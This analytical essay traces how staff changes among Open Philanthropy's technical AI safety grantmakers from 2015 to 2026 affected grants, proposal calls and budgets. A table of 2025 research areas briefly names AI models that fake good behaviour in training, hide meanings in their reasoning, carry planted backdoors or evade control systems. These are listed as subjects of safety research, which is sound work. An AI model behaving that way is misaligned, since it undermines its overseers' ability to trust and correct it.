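Before 2025, Open Philanthropy rarely had more than three or four people recommending technical AI safety grants at a time. Four people have led the work in turn since 2015, with a long gap after 2021 when nobody did. The fullest record of the early years is Ajeya Cotra's recruitment post *New roles on my team* (2023), which lists her predecessors. Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 but made no grants until late 2022, so she saw most of the earlier changes as a colleague in another role.

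| Period | Who investigated technical grants | Who was responsible above them |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to about 2019 | Daniel Dewey | Karnofsky, who shared sign-off with Tuna |
| About 2019 to 2021 | Dewey and Catherine Olsson, later under Nick Beckstead, with half of Asya Bergal's time | Karnofsky |
| 2021 to October 2022 | Karnofsky for large grants, Bergal for small ones | Karnofsky |
| October 2022 to July 2023 | Cotra | Karnofsky |
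| July 2023 to late 2024 | Cotra, with Max Nadeau from October 2023 | Berger and the remaining leaders, some of them temporary |
| Late 2024 to March 2025 | Peter Favaloro's team | Berger and the remaining leaders |
| Since March 2025 | Favaloro's team | Emily Oehlsen |

The right-hand column gives whoever held the senior post, who did not necessarily sign off every grant.

### The early officers

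Dewey ran the technical work at first, and Olsson had joined him by around 2019. By 2020 or 2021, Beckstead was managing them both. All three left for other jobs in 2021. Cotra said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that some of the people who had worked on the portfolio went to the FTX Foundation. The foundation was the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange and had become a rival funder of AI safety.

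The departures of 2021 moved authority over grants upwards. Karnofsky handled the larger grants himself, including Redwood's, so the person investigating a grant was also one of the most senior people who could approve it. Officers usually have to convince a superior, and that check is unlikely to have worked as before. Bergal took the smaller grants, including a fellowship for doctoral students and a request for proposals that Beckstead had started before he left.

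Bergal then moved full-time to capacity building, Open Philanthropy's term for recruiting and training people for the field, and Karnofsky turned to his own work on AI risk. Cotra remembered the technical portfolio as "somewhat orphaned" by the time she took an interest in it.

By Cotra's account, most decisions about technical grants until 2022 depended on whether staff judged the applicant to be a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She says staff had not worked out in detail how a given line of research would help prevent a disaster. If she is right, replacing an officer in those years would mostly have changed which researchers got money, and would have changed research topics only as a side effect. But Cotra was not on the team then, and her account also helped to justify the different method she wanted.

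### Cotra as the only grantmaker

When the FTX exchange collapsed in November 2022, hundreds of people risked losing grants its foundation had promised them. Open Philanthropy issued an emergency call for proposals. Cotra, who had never led a grant before that autumn, made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. By late January 2023 the emergency had eased and she was running a more normal programme.

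Later accounts disagree about when Cotra led the team. In the interview she said late 2023, while *Ajeya Cotra*, a staff page at METR, the AI-testing organisation she has since joined, gives 2024. Her October 2023 post is better evidence because she wrote it at the time and it names her as head of the team.

Observers in 2023 described Cotra as the only person evaluating technical grants at Open Philanthropy. That was accurate for most of the year, since Nadeau arrived only in October, according to Coefficient Giving's *Max Nadeau*. By then Cotra had recommended about $25 million in grants that year. She said this was considerably more than the programme had given in a typical earlier year, when it had employed more people. The size of the team is therefore a better guide to how much money depended on one person's judgment than to how much the programme spent.

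For renewals and for applicants who approached her, Cotra followed what she took to be Open Philanthropy's usual process and relied on the applicant's record and motives. For new work, she wanted to be able to defend a grant on its technical merits against well-informed critics on either side. This took months of reading and argument for each subject, so she limited it to one narrow field, tests of what AI agents can do. She objected to spreading money across many plausible subjects partly because she found it unsatisfying to support research she could not defend herself. Another officer with the same authority and budget might have been content to spread the money.

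### Karnofsky steps back, then leaves

According to *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024), Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and left on 29 April 2024. He stayed on the board, at least for the time being. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that his work no longer involved much grantmaking but that people were confused about this. He wanted to get away from the power dynamics of philanthropy, and he thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his part in its funding decisions, especially as his wife was the president of Anthropic, a leading AI company. None of these reasons concerns the direction of the technical grants.

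Karnofsky's stepping back in July 2023 mattered far more than his departure in April 2024. When he stepped back, Open Philanthropy lost a senior decision-maker on AI, and Cotra lost her manager and main adviser. By the time he left, he had been out of grantmaking for months, so his departure changed little except his affiliation. Dating the change from the public announcement of his exit would therefore place it nine months too late.

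Cotra said in her interview that she and Karnofsky had been used to arguing about the substance of her work, but the leaders who remained had less time and knew less about AI. She wrote a long memo proposing that Open Philanthropy form its own views about which technical research was worth funding and why, and she hoped the leaders would argue with her about it. As she remembers it, they had some doubts but told her "you can do that if you want".

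After Karnofsky withdrew, Cotra had more authority in practice and received less advice. In 2017 Karnofsky had expected senior staff to defer more to an officer as they came to understand each other. But they deferred to Cotra, a fairly new grantmaker, because they did not know the subject well enough to dispute her plan. Losing an expert at the top can therefore give an officer's preferences more weight, even when the rules do not change and the officer stays.

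Karnofsky's influence went beyond approving grants. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that he had driven the organisation's research on when powerful AI might arrive and how it might take control from people. She thought that under different leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do that research. A commenter under Karnofsky's farewell post, evidently Moskovitz since he wrote of "Cari and I", said that other advisers would probably never have mentioned AI to them. Cotra's testimony is a little stronger than this comment, since people tend to be generous in farewells and she also criticised Karnofsky for leaving her to work on separate projects that did not fit into a larger plan.

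### Why Cotra gave up the portfolio

Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Cotra decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Cotra herself explained that she was burnt out by mid-2024 and felt alone in the job. She found it hard to hire people for a method she had not fully defined, and hard to manage them without redoing their work. At one point several colleagues were working part-time on her call for proposals, and she suspected she would have got through the grants faster by herself. She began a four-month sabbatical in September 2024.

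The two explanations are compatible, but only Cotra's connects her decision with Karnofsky's. When her interviewer suggested that people often leave after losing a manager they worked well with, she agreed. If that was true in her case, the handover of the technical grants in 2024 was partly a delayed effect of the 2023 change in leadership. The choice of a new research direction seems to have played no part in the handover.

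### Favaloro's appointment

Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with long experience in technical AI safety to replace Cotra but did not find one. Favaloro took over Cotra's grant authority in late 2024. He was an economist by training who had overseen research on how to divide money among global catastrophic risks and had advised the leadership on its budgets, according to Coefficient Giving's *Peter Favaloro*.

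The leaders had searched for somebody with a different background and failed to find one, which makes it less likely that they chose Favaloro to carry out a new research agenda they had already settled on. A technical expert might have brought strong views about particular lines of research. Favaloro is an economist, and probably depends more on the officers below him and on outside researchers. That is a guess from his career, though, and he has had plenty of time since 2024 to form his own views.

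Berger said technical spending had grown too slowly mainly because qualified senior people were hard to hire and the results of earlier grants had been disappointing. Information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models, fared worse than research on making AI behave as intended. Open Philanthropy had recognised early that security was important, but for some years it made nobody clearly responsible for it.

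### A new leadership team

In March 2025 Berger announced that he and Oehlsen were the only members left from the leadership team he had described a year earlier. Most of the changes had little to do with AI grants. Otis Reid took charge of global health and wellbeing, Derek Hopf of operations, Naina Bajekal of communications and Liz Givens of partnerships with other donors. For part of 2024, several temporary leaders had served at the same time.

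Oehlsen's promotion did move authority over AI grants, because she took over the supervision of AI work in the same month she became president. She had joined in 2021 and had run the global health and wellbeing portfolio, where she oversaw more than $900 million in funding. Cotra described the job of directing work on global catastrophic risks as the one Karnofsky had held, which means it had been without a permanent holder for about 20 months. That period covers most of Cotra's time in charge of the technical grants and Favaloro's first few months.

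Tuna, who had been president before Oehlsen, became chair. Berger wrote that Tuna's responsibilities would stay the same.

After March 2025, the two most senior people responsible for the AI grants had both spent most of their time at Open Philanthropy on other causes. Berger admitted in the 2026 letter that he had at first doubted whether AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. If leaders funded only what they already favoured, replacing Karnofsky with Berger should have reduced AI's share of the budget. But Berger has written that each year of rapid AI progress made him take the subject more seriously, which would be a response to outside evidence.

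### Losing researchers who made no grants

Cotra returned from her sabbatical to help Oehlsen, mainly by reviewing what the organisation had funded, the results and each team's strategy. She held no grant portfolio in this job, but she may have had considerable influence because she was advising a new director who was learning the field. She found the work much better integrated than before.

Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson all left during 2025. Coefficient Giving described them as among its longest-serving staff working on big-picture AI strategy. They had written about when transformative AI might arrive, how suddenly it might come, and what dangers it might bring. None of them was choosing grants by then, so the funder lost their research advice but their departures did not change who decided grants.

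Two research teams closed in 2025, for different reasons. In the middle of the year, the leaders wound down the team that compared priorities across global catastrophic risks, and most of its members then moved to other posts in the organisation. Its last head explained that the specialist grant teams knew their own fields and people better, so the researchers had ended up doing miscellaneous projects for them. The worldview investigations team, to which Carlsmith belonged, closed in the second half of the year because its members had left for other jobs.

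These changes left few full-time researchers on the catastrophic-risk side of the organisation. In early 2026 Berger wrote that it increasingly needed people who could turn outside research into funding plans, and that rebuilding an AI research team might be a priority for the year. Without such a team, grantmakers would have to do more of that thinking themselves or get it from outside. Grantees' ideas might well carry more weight with a funder in that position, but the staff record alone is not enough to show that they did.

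The closure of the prioritisation team seems to have gone unannounced, so outsiders could easily have missed all this. Cotra recalled that Open Philanthropy published the strengths and weaknesses of its earliest program officers, along with the alternatives it had considered, but later stopped. The public therefore has less candid information about recent appointments than about the first ones.

### Fewer approvals

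Favaloro's team released a detailed request for technical proposals in early 2025, and Open Philanthropy changed its approval process to let the team move faster on it. By March 2026 other teams were considering similar changes. That spring George Rosenfeld, Oehlsen's deputy, and his colleague Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up grantmaking more generally. The organisation removed steps that caused delay and moved more decisions to the grantmakers who knew most about each case. As a result, a typical grant came to need only one other sign-off.

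Technical staff made more than 200 grants in 2025, or about four a week. No senior leader could have examined them all closely while also supervising policy, biosecurity and recruitment, so a change of this kind was hard to avoid.

This change moved grant authority down from senior staff to investigators. It does not count as turnover, since nobody had to leave, but it makes future turnover more important. A new officer with unusual tastes now has to persuade only one person, who may be relying on the officer's knowledge of the field.

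A new team also spread authority more widely. In 2025 Claire Zabel, who led capacity building in 2023, started Short Timelines Special Projects to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams divide the field by theme and hedge across possible arrival dates, while Zabel's team plans only for the early ones. Its members include program officers such as Ben Goldhaber, who joined in April 2026 to work on the governance of AI companies, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ben Goldhaber*.

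The boundary between the groups is loose. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Jake Mendel as a program officer for technical AI safety in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, while Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel* lists him as a senior program officer on Zabel's team. The more senior title suggests he joined Zabel's team later. In 2026 he was one of the two people who recommended Redwood's latest grant, so the main contact for a technical laboratory may no longer report to the head of technical grants.

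### The technical team in 2026

Favaloro still appears to lead technical grantmaking, and Coefficient Giving does not seem to have announced a successor as of December 2026. But he is no longer the only program director. According to Coefficient Giving's *Rossa O’Keeffe-O’Donovan*, another economist now has the same title after moving from research on global health priorities. It is unclear how the two divide decisions, so we can't assume that every recent grant was Favaloro's choice.

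The team has grown to about ten people, including Mendel. Coefficient Giving's staff pages for *Matt MacDermott*, *Aidan Ewart*, *Erin Robertson* and *Ben Bateman* show that all four arrived between January and May 2026. Bateman is chief of staff and Lucas Le Merlus Schmuck works on operations, so seven or eight people mainly choose grants. One of them, *Hazel Browne*, came in 2023 as a research fellow, according to Coefficient Giving's staff page. Nadeau, who joined Cotra's team in October 2023, seems to have worked on technical grants longer than anyone else on the team. No one who handled technical grants between 2015 and 2022 appears on the current team.

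Temporary staff also take part in grantmaking. MATS advertises places for fellows who would help lead grant investigations, pitch neglected work to possible grantees and perhaps draft a section of a future request for proposals. They would have about as much freedom as newly hired grantmakers. A fellow who drafts such a section could influence what many applicants propose, even after leaving.

Growth on this scale changes the effect of a departure. When Cotra stepped down, the programme lost the person who had chosen most of its recent grants. If one of eight grantmakers left now, colleagues would still know many of the grantees. But each grantmaker handles a lot of money, and a few may be the only specialists in a particular kind of research.

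### Changes that came from the donors

Tuna and Moskovitz, the main donors throughout, partly influenced the AI grants. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that they began with no preconceptions about where or how to give. They worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build the separate project that became Open Philanthropy, rather than hiring their own foundation staff. Donors who start this way depend heavily on advice, which fits Moskovitz's remark about Karnofsky.

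Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away their fortune during their lifetimes. By early 2025 Good Ventures was approaching the rate of spending this requires, and by March 2026 it was eager to give faster still. This change in the donors' plans raised budgets without replacing any grantmaker. The staff may have encouraged it, since in March 2025 Berger was already asking whether to advise the donors to spend significantly faster because of AI.

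Good Ventures' share of the funding has also fallen as new donors have joined. Across all causes, other donors supplied about 15 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and about a fifth in 2025. Berger warned that it was increasingly wrong to picture a single funder making decisions from the top, because these donors care about different causes and limit what their money can pay for. When one of them funds a technical laboratory, the decision is partly the donor's, even if a program officer recommended it.

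### AI policy grants as a comparison

The leadership of AI policy grantmaking was more stable. Muehlhauser led the governance and policy team in October 2023 and still led it in 2026. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said that he and Catherine Brewer had recommended giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

The technical and policy teams both lost Karnofsky's supervision in 2023, worked under temporary leaders and came under Oehlsen in 2025. Both drew mainly on Good Ventures' money and could see the same progress in AI. Only the technical team changed its own head during those three years. If technical grants changed sharply in late 2024 while policy grants did not, the change of leaders above both teams could not easily explain the difference. Favaloro's arrival might explain it, but so might something that affected only laboratory research, such as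 AI models becoming good enough to make new experiments possible.

Policy grants also faced pressures that technical grants largely did not. Berger described an organised lobby against AI safety regulation that grew stronger in 2024, and a decline in support among policymakers. Under those conditions, the policy portfolio could change even if the same person led it. The comparison has also become less clear-cut since Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney in 2026 to lead its AI policy work in Washington, although Muehlhauser stayed.

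## How the grants changed after each staff change

Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants changed after some of its staff changes, but they also changed while the same people stayed. Before its early officers left in 2021, it made four general support grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. The differences between these grants are a useful baseline because they show how much support for one grantee can change without turnover.

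### MIRI's grants, 2016 to 2020

MIRI was among the first organisations to argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy's staff found the research so hard to judge that, before making the grant, they commissioned reviews of five recent papers and results that MIRI considered its best.

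Daniel Dewey, who led the technical grants, explained the doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s … work* (2017). MIRI wanted a complete theory of how an ideal AI system should reason and decide, an agenda it called highly reliable agent design. Its research problems included how such a system should act when others can predict its choices, and how it should assign a probability to a mathematical statement that follows from its beliefs but would take too long to prove.

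MIRI argued, in Dewey's summary, that nobody will be able to intervene once some AI systems become capable enough, that designers without a satisfying account of reasoning will probably make many mistakes, and that even a minor mistake could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed that certain systems would pass a point of no return and that some mistakes would be disastrous, but doubted that MIRI's theory would prevent such mistakes. He had found no case of anyone using a complete theory of this kind to design or repair a real AI system. Few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic about the theory.

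Dewey gave the theory about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping researchers build safe systems if it matured and little other safety research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he expected more from training AI systems to reason as people do, using human examples and feedback. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that engineers often learn which tools to use from basic theory, as they had from the work of Shannon and Turing. Another commenter suspected that the training approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to criticise it.

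Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of this work, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it. But he thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about funding its growth. A few months later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, and the next two grants provided even more per year.

| Grant | Amount | Who investigated it or set the amount |
|---|---|---|
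| 2016 | $500,000 | Staff, after outside reviews |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Nick Beckstead |
| February 2019, increased in November | $2.65 million over two years, on top of the 2017 grant | A committee |
| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | The same committee |

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* names Beckstead, not Dewey, as the investigator. Open Philanthropy said it increased the grant mainly because of a very positive review by one outside machine-learning researcher, who praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one would look less like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research.

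Open Philanthropy set the amounts of the later grants by pooling the judgments of its committee for effective altruism support. The 2020 grant was worth $3.85 million a year, about three times the yearly value of the 2017 grant. The change of procedure may explain the increase, since a committee can settle on a figure that no single officer would have recommended. No officer's departure explains it, and Open Philanthropy wrote in both 2019 and 2020 that it saw the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI much as before.

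MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of its expected budget. MIRI therefore depended financially on a funder whose head of technical grants, Dewey, had publicly doubted its main agenda. But the money was general support, and it grew while the doubts remained, so MIRI had little financial reason to change its research to suit him. If Dewey had left in 2018, the committee might well have set the same amounts.

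MIRI's announcement of the 2020 grant also misstated who was paying, crediting $1.46 million to a new partnership between Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, a founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership after prosecutors charged Delo, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid the whole amount.

### From one subject to twenty-one

Calls for proposals show what staff want more directly than grants do, because grants also depend on who applies. In 2021, Beckstead and Asya Bergal requested proposals for projects on deep learning systems, the neural networks behind modern AI. The call had four themes: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. These themes continued after Beckstead left, since Bergal handled the resulting grants.

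Ajeya Cotra's call was much narrower. It offered money for benchmarks, or standard tests, of what AI agents can do. A profile of Cotra by Schmidt Sciences, another research funder, describes it as a $25 million programme, and Berger reported the same figure among the technical team's work for 2024. If the year's $46 million total includes all of that money, more than half of the total went to this one subject. By early 2025 the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the benchmarks to test whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

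Peter Favaloro's team took the opposite approach within months of succeeding Cotra. It listed 21 research areas, with advice from outside researchers, in Open Philanthropy's early 2025 *Request for Proposals*, which offered about $40 million over five months. The team marked eight areas as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others.

| Group | Favourites | Other areas | High bar |
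|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Inputs that make AI agents misbehave; tests of systems for controlling AI; planted backdoors and other stress tests; alternatives to adversarial training | Removing dangerous knowledge from models | |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Models that fake good behaviour in training; hidden meanings in written reasoning | Whether models have stable goals; whether they can hide dangerous behaviour; tricking human raters | |
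| Model transparency | Practical uses of interpretability | Monitoring internal activity; finding the concepts a model represents; simplified models for study; moving more reasoning into words; interpretability benchmarks | More transparent designs |
| Trust from first principles | Estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour | Theory of how models generalise | |
| Other approaches | | | Conceptual work on AI risk; wholly new ideas for aligning superintelligence |

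The expansion from one subject to 21 is the best evidence in these records that a new officer changed what the funder asked for. Soon after Cotra gave up the programme, it adopted the broad range of subjects that she had resisted. The team also acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", so different evaluators would presumably have produced a different list.

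But the list alone makes the break with Cotra's programme look bigger than it was. Open Philanthropy had recently opened a separate call for proposals for better tests of AI capabilities, so Cotra's subject continued even though it has no row in the table. Max Nadeau, who had worked under Cotra, was also still on the team.

Some interests lasted even longer. Interpretability was one of four themes in 2021 and made up much of the transparency group in 2025. The other three themes have looser counterparts in 2025. For example, work on tricking human raters follows from the earlier interest in human feedback. The themes probably lasted through a complete change of technical grantmakers because researchers outside the foundation had kept working on these questions.

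The preference for studying actual machine-learning systems also continued after the people who first held it had left. In 2017 Dewey doubted that abstract theory would apply to such systems. In 2025 applicants had to study large language models or produce insights that might plausibly transfer to them. A theorist in MIRI's old line of work could still apply, but would probably have faced the high bar for conceptual research.

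Luke Muehlhauser's policy team kept the same head, which allows a partial comparison with the technical team. The policy team issued its first call for proposals in 2024, and *Announcing Open Philanthropy’s AI governance and policy RFP* lists six subjects: technical governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was still inviting applications in January 2026. The technical team, by contrast, changed its head and replaced its call. This difference is consistent with an effect of turnover, but two teams are too few to establish one.

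### Calls for founders

In late 2025 Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted. He described a different kind of search, which he calls active grantmaking, in which staff define an organisation that would fill a gap, look for somebody to found it, and persuade that person to take the money. The founder can reshape the plan, but the funder has usually chosen the subject.

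His examples of gaps were:

- policy advice and advocacy in neglected countries
- better written specifications of how AI models should behave
- protection of AI models against theft
- tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use
- ways for companies and countries to calm a crisis
- a better system for reporting AI incidents
- technology for verifying international AI treaties

Little on Muehlhauser's list overlaps with the technical call of early 2025. He had led the policy team throughout, so a change of leadership does not explain the list. It reflects what policy staff wanted, which differed from what technical staff wanted.

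In September 2026 the foundation opened a public search for founders across AI safety. Emily Oehlsen, Jake Mendel and Ryan Fugate led the project, and they are evidently the "Emily, Jake, Ryan" who signed Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* with the rest of the team. *Project Tailwind* calls for institutions comparable to aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists funding of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and in some cases more than $200 million to expand. Grants under the 2025 call typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million.

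Project Tailwind ties each proposed initiative to a particular staff member. According to Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, each idea on its list has the endorsement of a grantmaker who has thought about the problem and wants to fund a solution. If that person leaves, the idea may lose its only informed supporter. The foundation says the list is far from complete and invites better ideas, which gives outsiders some influence over the choice of subjects.

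Most grants of this kind would change the field through selection, because they fund new organisations. But applicants may also propose a new team inside an existing organisation, which would then add the funder's subject to its agenda. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the organisation had wanted to do so anyway.

In the March 2026 letter from Coefficient Giving, Berger warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who only carry out the funder's vision. He also wanted staff to take responsibility for whole problems, as Lewis Bollard had done in farm animal welfare since 2015, and admitted that the two aims conflict.

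### How far the money grew

Technical AI safety grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, from $46 million to $157 million. According to Berger, the field had lacked useful research directions, but better AI models changed that, and by early 2025 it was mainly short of money and people. The team responded with the 21-area call and a faster approval process.

This account combines outside evidence with staff decisions. Everyone could see that models had improved, but Favaloro's team chose to write a broad call. The team probably started work on the call before the early-2025 evidence that Berger cites, because a detailed guide to 21 areas takes time to prepare. That evidence may better explain why spending went so far beyond the planned $40 million, although some of the year's grants came from outside the call.

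Part of the rise was a recovery from Cotra's last year, when a shortage of grantmakers had kept spending low. A fully staffed team under Cotra might have spent much more in 2025 as well, perhaps on fewer subjects.

A wider total helps separate the technical team's grants from the rest of the organisation's. Coefficient Giving committed a total of $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Subtracting the technical grants from these totals gives the results below, provided that both sets of figures use the same accounting.

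| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | 241% |
| Security and fieldbuilding | $122 million | $194 million | 59% |
| Total | $168 million | $351 million | 109% |

Oehlsen began supervising all this work in March 2025, and it drew mainly on the same donors. If the new leadership or the donors' eagerness had been the only cause, the totals in the two rows should have grown at more similar rates. Something specific to technical research must account for much of the difference, but Favaloro's arrival and the better AI models came within a few months of each other, so their effects cannot be separated using the totals.

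Grants rose more the following year, with no change of chief executive, president or head of technical grants. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff would spend their time creating new organisations. By September, Oehlsen expected commitments of more than $1 billion. The foundation committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

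Oehlsen had come to expect transformative AI sooner, mainly because of progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents and AI companies' revenue growth. She also wanted grantees to expand before a possible wave of new donations arrived. The $160 million grant to Resolution exceeded the technical budget for 2025. New grantmakers had joined by then and the approval rules had changed again, so staffing probably affected how quickly the foundation could spend, but the total tripled without a change of senior decision-maker.

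The 2026 figure includes multi-year commitments, so it overstates yearly spending. Redwood's $70 million covers two years, and Epoch AI's $68 million covers three. Per year, Epoch's grant is still more than two and a half times its previous support. Muehlhauser, who was still in his post, helped recommend it, so large increases also went to grantees whose officer at their main funder had not changed.

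Redwood's funding has continued through several staff changes. It depended at first on one senior person, Karnofsky, who handled the early grants himself, and Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended the latest one. But Redwood is an unusually successful grantee, so its history is little guide to how many weaker grantees a new officer dropped.

### Splitting a change into redirection and selection

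A funder's portfolio can shift because existing grantees change their research or because money moves to other grantees. Grant totals and calls for proposals do not show how much each contributed, but a simple calculation can, using each grantee's share of the funder's money and the share of its work that concerns the topic, both before and after the staff change.

Suppose a funder supports grantees A and B, and newcomer C arrives after a new officer takes over. The figures are invented.

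| Grantee | Share of money | Share of its work on the topic | Redirection | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% → 30% | 20% → 40% | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| B | 40% → 40% | 50% → 50% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0% → 30% | 90% → 90% | 0 | +0.27 |
| Total | | | +0.09 | +0.18 |

Before the handover, the topic's share of the portfolio is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. Afterwards it is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.59. The increase is 0.27, and the formula for dividing it is:

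change = Σ (average money share × change in topic share) + Σ (average topic share × change in money share)

The first sum is redirection and the second is selection. Each average is the midpoint of the figures before and after. A's average money share is 45 per cent and its topic share rose by 20 percentage points, so its redirection term is 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09. Its selection term is 0.30 × −0.30 = −0.09, which is negative because money moved away from a grantee that did some work on the topic. C's selection term is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, which brings total selection to 0.18. Redirection accounts for a third of the change and selection for two thirds.

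Using averages is a convention. Redirection would be 0.12 if the calculation used A's share of the money before the handover, and 0.06 if it used the share afterwards. An analyst who reports only one of these figures can make redirection look twice or half as important as an analyst who reports the other.

The assumption about newcomers affects the result even more. The table assumes that C already spent 90 per cent of its time on the topic before it got any money. If C instead spent only 50 per cent and changed its plans to win the grant, it adds 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06 to redirection, and its selection term falls to 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. For the whole portfolio, redirection becomes 0.15 and selection 0.12, which reverses the conclusion. A grant list cannot settle which case is right, because it doesn't record how C spent its time before the grant.

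People can also move between grantees. If former researchers from A founded C, the calculation records selection between organisations, even though the same people may have changed subject. This could happen often in a field where the main funder recruits founders.

A smaller share of a growing budget can still be more money. If the invented funder's budget had grown as Open Philanthropy's technical budget did, from $46 million to $157 million, A's grants would have risen from $27.6 million to $47.1 million while its share halved. A would have been under little financial pressure. Selection is therefore less severe during rapid growth than within a fixed budget, where every newcomer takes money from somebody else.

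Even a perfect calculation would not show why A redirected its work. The formula gives 0.09 whether A did so to please the new officer or because better AI models made the topic more useful.

The foundation's public grants database would not give reliable shares of funding either. Berger wrote in 2025 that it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. If a laboratory received $5 million from Good Ventures one year, then $2 million from Good Ventures and $3 million from another donor the next, the database would show a 60 per cent cut, even though the laboratory received the same total on the same officer's recommendation. Berger was considering abandoning the database.

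The error grows as other donors become more important, so it is largest for the handovers since 2024. To apply the formula to Favaloro's appointment, a researcher would need grantees' own accounts and a record of what they worked on before and after it.

### The 2023 succession as a test

Karnofsky's withdrawal from the leadership in July 2023 is a cleaner test because someone made a prediction at the time. When Berger became sole chief executive, a forum reader asked whether the funder might now give less to reducing long-term risks, since Berger came from the global health side. A commenter who was evidently Moskovitz replied that he expected this funding to increase. He said the donors thought they were giving too little to prevent catastrophes, partly because FTX's foundation had collapsed and partly because he now expected powerful AI sooner. They had also not spent their full budget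 the year before.

Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding doubled in 2025 and were on course to reach about six times their 2024 level in 2026. These figures contradict the reader's worry, and a leader's background in another cause turned out to be a poor guide to the AI budget. The worry might have seemed reasonable for the first 18 months, as Berger himself judged that technical spending had grown too slowly in 2024.

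The same three kinds of AI work, not counting AI policy grants, also grew as a share of Coefficient Giving's total, from roughly a quarter in 2024 to about a third in 2025. The funder directed just over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, up by more than half from 2024.

Global health funding also grew, and recently it has grown very fast. Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to charities recommended by GiveWell in 2024. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving had set aside $1 billion for them that year and described the increase as a one-off surge. By the end of November, the foundation had announced another $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

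Between 2024 and 2026, money for GiveWell's recommendations rose more than elevenfold and the AI total about sixfold. That difference is weak evidence that Berger favours global health, because GiveWell's charities are only part of the global health programme, and Reid attributes the new commitments to an expected increase in philanthropic money, which is also one of Oehlsen's reasons for spending more on AI. The donors' decision to give faster let both causes grow, so Berger did not have to choose between them. Grants made under a fixed budget would have been better evidence of whether he favoured one.

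The purpose of the AI grants could have changed even while the total rose. In October 2025 the foundation gave its programme on "potential risks" from advanced AI a new name, "Navigating Transformative AI", and said it might also support work on the technology's benefits. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) said that the foundation was not leaving any area of grantmaking and that the vast majority of its AI money still went towards preventing catastrophes. The large 2026 grants to Redwood and Resolution are consistent with that statement.

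Karnofsky had pressed the case for AI safety longer than Berger had, so if he had stayed, he might have raised the budget sooner or replaced Cotra more quickly. AI giving did not fall as predicted, but the change of leader may have delayed its rise. Good Ventures withdrew from some other areas in 2024, but that was the donors' decision.

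## Why AI safety grantees changed direction

A grantee's history sometimes shows whether it changed direction because of new evidence or because of new staff at its funder, which grant totals cannot show. Five tests help distinguish the two causes.

| Test | Suggests the grantee followed evidence | Suggests it followed the funder's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | It changed direction before the staff change | It changed soon afterwards |
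| Comparison | Researchers without the funder's money made the same shift | Only the funder's grantees did |
| Result | A finding or a failed project came first and explains the shift | Nothing in the research explains it |
| Cost | It kept to its view when that put its income at risk | It changed its view when its income was at risk |
| Champion | The work continued after its main supporter at the funder left | The work stopped soon after that person left |

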